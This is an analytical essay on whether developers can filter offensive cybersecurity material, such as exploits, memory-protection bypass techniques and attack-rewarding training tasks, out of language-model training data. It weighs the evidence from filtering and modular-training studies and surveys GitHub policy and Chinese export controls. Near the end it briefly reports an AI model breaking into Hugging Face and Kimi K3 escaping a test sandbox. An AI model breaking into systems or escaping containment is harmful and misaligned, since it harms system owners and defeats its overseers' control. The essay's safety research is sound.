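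The Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* found no stated reason for the ban and argued that it achieved nothing for security, because the code was already out. Reinhardt, in *GitHub banned the researcher dropping Windows zero-days*, thinks the exploits probably did meet GitHub's standard, since attackers were using them, but this is uncertain because the policy also requires attackers to be using GitHub to distribute the code. Closing a whole account also goes well beyond putting one copy behind a login. Reinhardt considers the 2026 ban easier to defend than the 2021 removal, partly because of a mistaken belief that nobody was exploiting ProxyLogon. The cases do differ in that Exchange owners had a patch to install in 2021.

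Microsoft's position was much stricter than GitHub's policy. Its *A shared responsibility* (2026) called putting exploit code for unpatched flaws into the hands of bad actors "never justifiable" and mentioned the company's legal unit. Researchers took this as a threat. Microsoft then said it had no intention of pursuing people for conducting or publishing research, according to The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*.

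### Deadlines and export controls

Organisations that handle vulnerability reports accept that the details will become public eventually, and mostly regulate the timing. Reinhardt lists their usual deadlines, after which they publish whether or not the software's maker has produced a patch. Project Zero allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports, allows 120.

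China's draft export controls, published a week before the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro, apply to AI technology instead of exploit code. The commerce and science ministries released the draft on 16 October 2026 as a revision of the country's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only under restrictions. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted one, and that 23 of the 40 concern AI. AI for generating malware would go on the prohibited list, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that AI for discovering vulnerabilities would only be restricted, so companies could presumably still export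 it if they followed the rules.

The draft would cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it would exempt API access, in which foreign customers send requests to a model running on the developer's servers. A Chinese company could therefore sell access to a model that it might not be allowed to hand over. This fits the usual worry about open weights, although the official rationale also includes keeping core technology in China.

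The effect on open-weight developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai depends largely on how officials decide whether a general model contains the prohibited technology. Nearly any capable coding model can write some malware. If officials judged models by what they can do, filtering cyber content from training data might help a developer comply, but only if it lowered the model's measured skill. If they judged what the developer deliberately built, leaving malware-writing tasks out of training might be enough. The draft may also change before the ministries adopt it.

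### What a training filter cannot see

GitHub decides whether to restrict an exploit based on events around it, such as abuse reports and ongoing attacks, but a developer assembling a training corpus has only the file and perhaps its date. The code of the Papercrane exploit is the same the day after the patch, when most servers are still vulnerable, as it is two years later.

Developers could filter exploits by date, but this would let nearly all of them through. By the time a company has collected data and trained and released a model, the 30-day limit proposed in GitHub's consultation would have expired for almost every exploit in the data. Most of the live attacks that could justify a restriction would also be over. The case for a filter therefore depends on the techniques a model could learn from old exploits.

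Mistakes in filtering training data are also harder to correct than mistakes in moderating GitHub. GitHub can restore a file in minutes, and the owner of a restricted project can appeal. The author of an exploit guide will probably never learn that a developer's filter deleted it, and putting it back into pretraining would mean training the model again. The developer could add the guide in later training at much lower cost. Leaving a harmful exploit in the data is the opposite mistake, and it can't be undone once an open-weight model is public.

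Because GitHub welcomes exploit code, the code will keep reaching training corpora. A virus scan like the one the StarCoder team ran will often miss a proof of concept written for research. Later removals by GitHub wouldn't help much either, because they leave other copies in place and a corpus collected earlier still contains the original. GitHub allows such code because it considers sharing it useful to researchers on balance, so a developer can't assume that a file on GitHub is safe to train on.

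GitHub also recommends that owners label potentially harmful research code with a disclaimer. A filter could search for these disclaimers, but they are optional and criminals have little reason to add them, so the filter would mostly remove the work of more careful researchers.

Moussouris's 2021 argument that public exploits push organisations to patch has little force against filtering, because exploits left out of a training corpus remain public. The complaint about conflicts of interest is more relevant. Microsoft now trains its own AI models, and it could filter out exploits for Windows more thoroughly than those for its competitors' products. Jang noticed within hours that the exploit was gone from GitHub, but outsiders could hardly detect this bias unless Microsoft published what it had removed.

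## Which kinds of cyber material could a narrow filter target?

A developer cannot tell from a file who will use it, so a filter can only exclude certain kinds of material. Two kinds look worth trying to filter out: detailed explanations of how to defeat a program's memory protections, and reinforcement-learning tasks that reward a model for breaking into software. The other candidates are mostly too useful to defenders or too easy for a good programmer to reinvent. These judgements rest on indirect evidence, because nobody appears to have trained a large model with only one kind of material removed.

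### Four tests

A narrow filter should target material that helps attackers much more than defenders, because filtering takes it away from both. The material should also be something a model can't work out from general coding skill, because otherwise removing it would have no effect.

A classifier has to recognise the material, which is difficult even in biology. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the hazardous biology, but that only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. Cybersecurity is probably harder, because attackers and defenders use the same vocabulary.

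Finally, the material should be small in volume, so that the model loses little else, though a small target is also harder to filter precisely. The exploit archives, competition write-ups and hacking tutorials that researchers have counted contain roughly 80 million tokens, or 0.0005 per cent of a corpus of 15 trillion. These are samples, so the true total is larger. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everything else would delete 15 billion harmless tokens, about 200 for each token of the target. A corpus could lose a thousandth of its text without much harm, but much of the wrongly flagged text would be about low-level programming. A developer could have a larger model check the flagged text before deleting it.

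### The Effective Altruism Forum proposal

In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer with a background in cybersecurity proposed leaving offensive security information out of the training data of leading models. This included specific vulnerabilities and exploits, including all CVEs, and general information about types of vulnerability, memory protections, ways around them, and security tools. The writer thought it more debatable whether to exclude the source code of frequently attacked software, such as Linux's network code, and technical details of real incidents.

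The writer argued that such material is easy to detect, unnecessary for most legitimate users, and self-contained enough for a model to do without. Specialists could train their own narrow models.

Most of the material on the post's list doesn't help attackers more than defenders. People mainly use CVE entries to learn what to update. Programmers need to know about memory protections to switch them on. Services such as OSS-Fuzz use fuzzers, which are also on the list, to test programs with random inputs and find bugs before attackers do. Removing Linux's network code would deprive a model of good examples of systems programming, and an attacker's agent could still download the code.

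The claim about detection is also weak. One of the listed flaws, following an invalid pointer, is one of the most common programming bugs, and many harmless discussions mention it. The writer also expected that a filter could miss a moderate amount of material without much harm, because models learned so little from each example. But Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models learn more from each example, so even small amounts of mislabelled text could teach a dangerous skill.

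The proposal's timing argument has held up least well. The writer reasoned that a model without this knowledge would have to look it up as an agent or reinvent it, and both abilities seemed further away than the risks. Agents now routinely look up exploits, and Claude Mythos Preview has found and exploited flaws that nobody had described. But techniques for bypassing memory protections are a more promising target than the rest of the list.

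### Six narrower targets

Attackers gain far more than defenders from malware and ransomware source code, and there is little of it in public code. A filter would be only fair at recognizing it, because scanners miss unfamiliar samples. The main weakness of filtering this code is that general programming skill can substitute for most of it. Ransomware encrypts files and deletes the originals, and a legitimate encrypted-backup program does much of the same. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026) studied malicious code written by general language models, running it in an isolated sandbox with decoy files. Those models had presumably seen some malware in training, so the study does not show how a filtered model would do, but little in such a program seems to depend on rare knowledge.

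Tools for evading detection are harder to judge, because penetration testers sometimes need them and detection engineers need to understand them. An article on how malware hides often reads much like an article on how to find it, so a classifier would have trouble telling them apart. General coding skill can also replace some of this knowledge. For example, any model that can restructure code can attempt the common technique of rewriting a malicious program so that it works the same way but no longer matches a known pattern. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* measures how much such code varies and cites reports that attackers already use language models this way. Knowledge of how a particular security product works is more specialised, but it goes out of date as the product changes.

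Techniques for defeating modern memory protections are better candidates for a narrow filter. They would help an attacker turn the Papercrane flaw from a crash into control of the server. Few defenders need them, mainly penetration testers, exploit developers and the engineers who design the protections. The techniques have distinctive names, although research papers proposing new protections also describe the attacks those protections are meant to stop. General coding skill does not seem to fully replace knowledge of the techniques, since Kimi K3 matched GLM-5.3 on two coding tests but did much worse at exploitation. But reading about the techniques is evidently not enough, because Kimi K3 scored zero in the UK AISI and CAISI test, and it is not known whether reading about them is necessary.

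Industrial control systems are the computers that operate equipment such as power stations and waterworks. Attacks on them can cause physical harm, and few people need detailed instructions for carrying them out. These attacks depend on facts about particular equipment, so the subject is closer to biology than most hacking is, and filtering has worked best on that kind of factual knowledge. But attackers also learn much of this from the manuals, which engineers need. A filter could remove accounts of attacks and keep the manuals, but an AI agent could then combine a manual with general hacking skill. No published proposal appears to single out this material, and nobody seems to have counted it.

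Exploits for very recent vulnerabilities strongly favour attackers for a few weeks, until most people have installed the patch. A developer could recognise many of them by date, but removing them would achieve little, since agents can look them up and most will be old by the time the model comes out. Refusals suit this target better than a filter, except when a developer trains a model on newly disclosed flaws shortly before releasing it and could leave those flaws out.

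Security tasks in reinforcement learning are the easiest to recognise, because the developer built, bought or downloaded each one. Each task also comes with a program that decides what earns a reward, so the developer can sort tasks by what they reward instead of by vocabulary. A task that rewards running commands on someone else's server teaches attack skills, and one that rewards a repair that still passes the software's tests teaches defensive skills. A task that rewards causing a crash falls in between. General coding skill makes up for some of the lost practice, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved about four-fifths of Moonshot's exploit tasks after the company had removed security tasks and other cyber data from the model's later training.

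| Material | Helps attackers much more | Recognisable | Small | Not replaced by coding skill | Who has proposed or done it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All offensive security information, including CVEs | No | Partly | Fairly | Mostly not | The Effective Altruism Forum post | Too broad |
| Malware and ransomware source code | Yes | Known samples only | Yes | No | The StarCoder team and Beam's developers removed it | Cheap, but little effect |
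| Tools for evading detection | Mostly | Poorly | Probably | Partly | Beam's developers removed operational attack techniques; Anthropic blocks such requests | Weak |
| Techniques for defeating memory protections | Mostly | Fairly well | Yes | Probably | The Forum post; Beam's developers removed exploit collections | Best target among texts |
| Attacks on industrial control systems | Yes | Probably | Probably | Partly | Apparently nobody | Worth an experiment |
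| Exploits for very recent vulnerabilities | For a few weeks | Yes, by date | Yes | No | A commenter on GitHub's 2021 draft, for hosting; the company Irregular, for refusals | Better handled by refusals |
| Security tasks in reinforcement learning | If they reward attacks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Moonshot removed them | Cheapest to try |

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A security article might contain 300 tokens of working exploit code and 2,500 tokens on finding and updating vulnerable servers. A document filter has to keep or delete the whole article. Rathi and Radford tested a way to remove only the unwanted tokens.

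Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They aimed to remove medical knowledge and keep related biology. To label individual tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can describe in words. They picked 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. A token next to a marked one needed only a weak match, so that the filter would catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just its last word.

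Running Gemma over an entire corpus would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce its labels. They found that a small model pretrained on relevant text made a better classifier than a larger general one. Suryanto and colleagues built their classifier for security text from a general model, so starting from a model pretrained on security text might improve it.

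Rathi and Radford used the labels in two ways. In masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training ignores how well it predicts them. In removal, training also ignores those predictions, and a meaningless placeholder replaces the tokens in the text. Removal was more effective.

The researchers measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the largest model with token removal, this was about 1/7,000 of the computing used to train the filtered model. With document filtering, it was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other sciences.

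The 7,000-fold figure measures how well a model predicts text, and does not mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much effort. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one, the model with token removal needed 13 times as much text as an unlearned model. That is a substantial advantage, but much smaller than 7,000-fold. The researchers also flipped some labels at random, and even a small rise in the error rate made filtering considerably less effective.

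### Whether hacking has separable tokens

In biology, a short list of words can be enough to target hazardous knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) used only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "influenza", to mark the knowledge that its method would confine to one part of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting that part worsened the model's predictions on hazardous biology far more than on ordinary web text, even after some retraining.

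Hacking has less vocabulary of its own. Rathi and Radford give "virus" as an example of a token whose meaning depends entirely on context, since it could belong to virology or computer security. Words such as "pointer", "buffer" and "injection" are part of ordinary programming. The key sentence in a write-up of the Papercrane flaw might be "the program reserves 64 bytes for the title and never checks the length", and no single token in it is about hacking. Exploit code is a sequence of ordinary instructions, numbers and function names that is dangerous because of how they fit together, so masking a few of them would leave most of the method readable.

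Token filtering could still help with mixed documents, for example by deleting the 300 tokens of exploit code from the security article and keeping the rest. It might also work for the names and explanations of established exploitation techniques, which are more distinctive. A cyber classifier would have to mark whole passages of code, and finding where they begin and end would depend on understanding what the code does.

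Models trained with token removal could still tell medical text from other text, and after training they refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. But they were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A cyber-filtered model might similarly recognise a security question without being able to tell whether it concerned attack or defence, which would make it hard to teach the model to refuse only attacks. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* is somewhat more encouraging about separating attack from defence in an ordinary model. It trained a finished model to do badly on offensive security questions while still answering general computing questions well.

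Rathi and Radford also point out that text can teach a skill without being about that skill. A clear guide to debugging memory errors, for example, might greatly improve a model's hacking without looking like security text. They suggest directly estimating how much each piece of data contributes to a capability and filtering on that. For hacking, this would be a better criterion than topic, but a developer would need a model that can already build exploits to measure the contribution. The measurement might also show that much of the influential text is ordinary code that nobody would want to delete.

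### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Another approach is to keep the data but control where in the model the knowledge is stored. Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each batch of text. With this approach, text on a chosen subject can adjust only a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes before release.

Shilov and colleagues reserved a small share of the units in each layer. Training on text labelled dangerous adjusted only those units, which were switched off for text labelled safe. Unlabelled text adjusted the whole model. They tested the method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. It removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at the same level of general knowledge, and needed about 6 per cent more computing. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning,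 as much as after strict document filtering and seven times as much as after unlearning.

The advantage over filtering is greatest when labels are missing, because once the reserved part has specialised, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to adjust that part too. This could matter for security, where much of the relevant material is unlabelled, such as the Papercrane commit that reads only "handle long titles". But the reserved part might also absorb ordinary debugging skill along with exploit knowledge, and the developer would then delete both.

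In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with separate removable modules for cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run produced a model that a developer could serve with any combination of modules switched on, whereas filtering needed a separate run for each of the five versions tested. Removing modules closely matched filtering in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and did much better when half the training text had no label. Without the modules, the model predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 60 per cent of the computing, while a filtered model did as well as one trained with 85 per cent.

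The cybersecurity result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The module learned from 40 million tokens of research papers on security, networking and operating systems, while ordinary code went into the main part of the model. One of the sample "cyber" sentences defines the success rate of attacks on an image or text classifier, which has little to do with breaking into servers. Roland and colleagues measured only text prediction. They acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with useful ones, and they do not know whether the separation would survive post-training.

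Both methods have to be in place from the start of pretraining. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead started with finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues added eight experts to each layer, copied from those the router most favoured on hazardous text compared with general text, and trained the router to send hazardous text to the copies. They then deleted the copies and applied a light version of RMU, the unlearning method introduced with WMDP, to remove remaining hazardous knowledge. The developer keeps the full model for authorised users and publishes the reduced one. Maier describes Kimi K3 as a mixture-of-experts model, so Moonshot could in principle try this without pretraining again.

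The table shows percentage scores on WMDP-Cyber, where guessing would get 25%. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, with no hacking material added.

| Model | Original | Added experts kept | Added experts removed | Removed, then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 29.8 |
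| Gemma 4 | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 35.7 | 34.0 |

Someone who downloads the public model can only fine-tune it after the experts have been removed, as in the second-to-last column. Scores there rose by 6 to 10 points even with harmless training data, and an attacker would train on exploits. Jin and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the removal holds up well, but in that test the developer fine-tunes the model before removing the experts.

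The method also worked less cleanly for cybersecurity than for biology. After training, the added experts received 65 to 76 per cent of the router's weight on hazardous biology text but 35 to 47 per cent on hazardous cyber text. Jin and colleagues attribute this to a smaller collection of cyber text. On Qwen3.5, removing the experts alone lowered the score to 43.2, while applying the RMU clean-up to the original model, without relocation, lowered it to 31.8. Most of the effect could therefore come from ordinary unlearning. The version for authorised users also lost knowledge, which is a drawback if they are penetration testers. None of the tests involved programming or building an exploit.

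### A separate model for vetted users

If a filter removes something that specialists need, the developer could train a second version of the model that includes it. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. Roland and colleagues call separate models the gold standard for controlling access, but say that training many versions is too expensive at the largest scale.

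Filtering only cybersecurity material would require just two models. The developer could pretrain one on filtered data, then copy it and continue training the copy on the security material. In experiments by Roland and colleagues, copies trained this way performed about as well as models that had seen the specialised text from the beginning. However, the extra text was only 1 per cent of the total and the tests measured prediction, so a model might not recover practical hacking skill as easily. Ovadia and colleagues provide some support from actual security text. Their extra training stage improved a small model's answers at little cost.

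Microsoft already runs a security model alongside a general one, though it did not filter the general one. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Microsoft built MAI-Cyber-1-Flash on decades of its own security data. But Microsoft leaves the hardest tenth of the work to GPT-5.4, so a small specialist would not replace a strong general model for such jobs, and the vetted version would have to be a full-sized copy.

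Vetting takes time and does not suit every defender. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* notes that Anthropic's programme for authorised security research began only after the paper's data collection had finished. Vetted access works least well for open-weight developers. They cannot publish the unfiltered version without undoing the filter, and hosting it themselves would shut out defenders who, like Hugging Face, want to keep their logs in-house. A developer could license the weights to a few security companies, but a single leak would make the unfiltered version available to everyone.

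### Filtering by topic or by training stage

The candidates in the table differ by topic. A developer can also choose which stage of training to filter, as Moonshot did when it removed cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training without retraining the base model.

Filtering only the data used after pretraining takes less compute, because the filtered and unfiltered models can share one pretraining run. The developer can also reverse the decision later. The material is easier to inspect, since a team can read the checking program of every security task but not 15 trillion tokens of web text. However, the base model keeps whatever it learned from exploit write-ups in pretraining.

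Filtering by topic closes this gap only if it covers every training stage, because practice in later stages can teach much of the technique again. Filtering works best when it targets a narrow topic and removes it from pretraining, mid-training and post-training. Beam's developers filtered by topic but have not published a comparison with an unfiltered version.

A developer with money for only one of them should probably start by removing the tasks that reward attacks. This costs little and leaves the reading material defenders use. Repeating Moonshot's comparison on a harder test would also show fairly quickly whether removing them makes a difference.

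### The case for a narrow filter

The most defensible filter would remove exploit code and detailed write-ups on defeating memory protections from every stage of training, along with reinforcement-learning tasks that reward gaining code execution. It would keep CVE entries, advisories, patches, detection rules, incident reports and general explanations of how attacks work. Programmers and most defenders would lose very little, and penetration testers who lost more could apply for access to a less filtered model.

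A narrow filter could target material on turning a crash into control of the machine, the step at which models differ most. It is one of the few safeguards on an open-weight model that a user cannot simply switch off. It might also stop a beginner whose downloaded exploit fails.

The danger can also come from the model itself. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox. The Effective Altruism Forum post also argued that a model that knows less about breaking into computers is less dangerous if it starts acting against its developer's wishes. Rathi and Radford add that filtering is useful even when a model could look up or work out what is missing. The model would have to reason about the subject at length, which gives a monitoring system more to examine. This benefit applies to models that run on a developer's own servers, so the case for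 filtering extends beyond open-weight models.

### The case that no narrow filter is worth its cost

Most of the evidence for filtering comes from removing whole subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively across broad domains than for narrower behaviours. A filter for a few exploitation techniques is much narrower than one for hazardous biology, and it leaves in all the related text from which a capable model could reconstruct those techniques. Broadening the filter to all security text would solve that problem, but it would harm defenders most.

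Models may also be held back more by poor reliability than by missing knowledge. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 appears to trail the best closed models less in basic security knowledge than in staying coherent through a long operation, recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a completed attack. Every publicly tested model scored zero on Irregular's suite of long attack scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models began to succeed in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now done so too. Every large coding project that developers train on improves this kind of reliability, and no developer will give up that training. If general training keeps making models more reliable, removing a few write-ups will matter less.

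The write-ups would also remain on the web, where an agent could read them. Developers of closed models have other safeguards, and filtering an open-weight model protects little while anyone can download an unfiltered model of similar skill for free.

Testing whether a filter works also takes a lot of compute. Medicine was a good test case for Rathi and Radford because even a model with 1.8 billion parameters learns enough of it for filtering to cause a measurable drop. Small models cannot build exploits with or without the data, so a trial on one would show no difference. A developer would have to pretrain a large model on filtered data and put it through full post-training to learn whether the missing text mattered.
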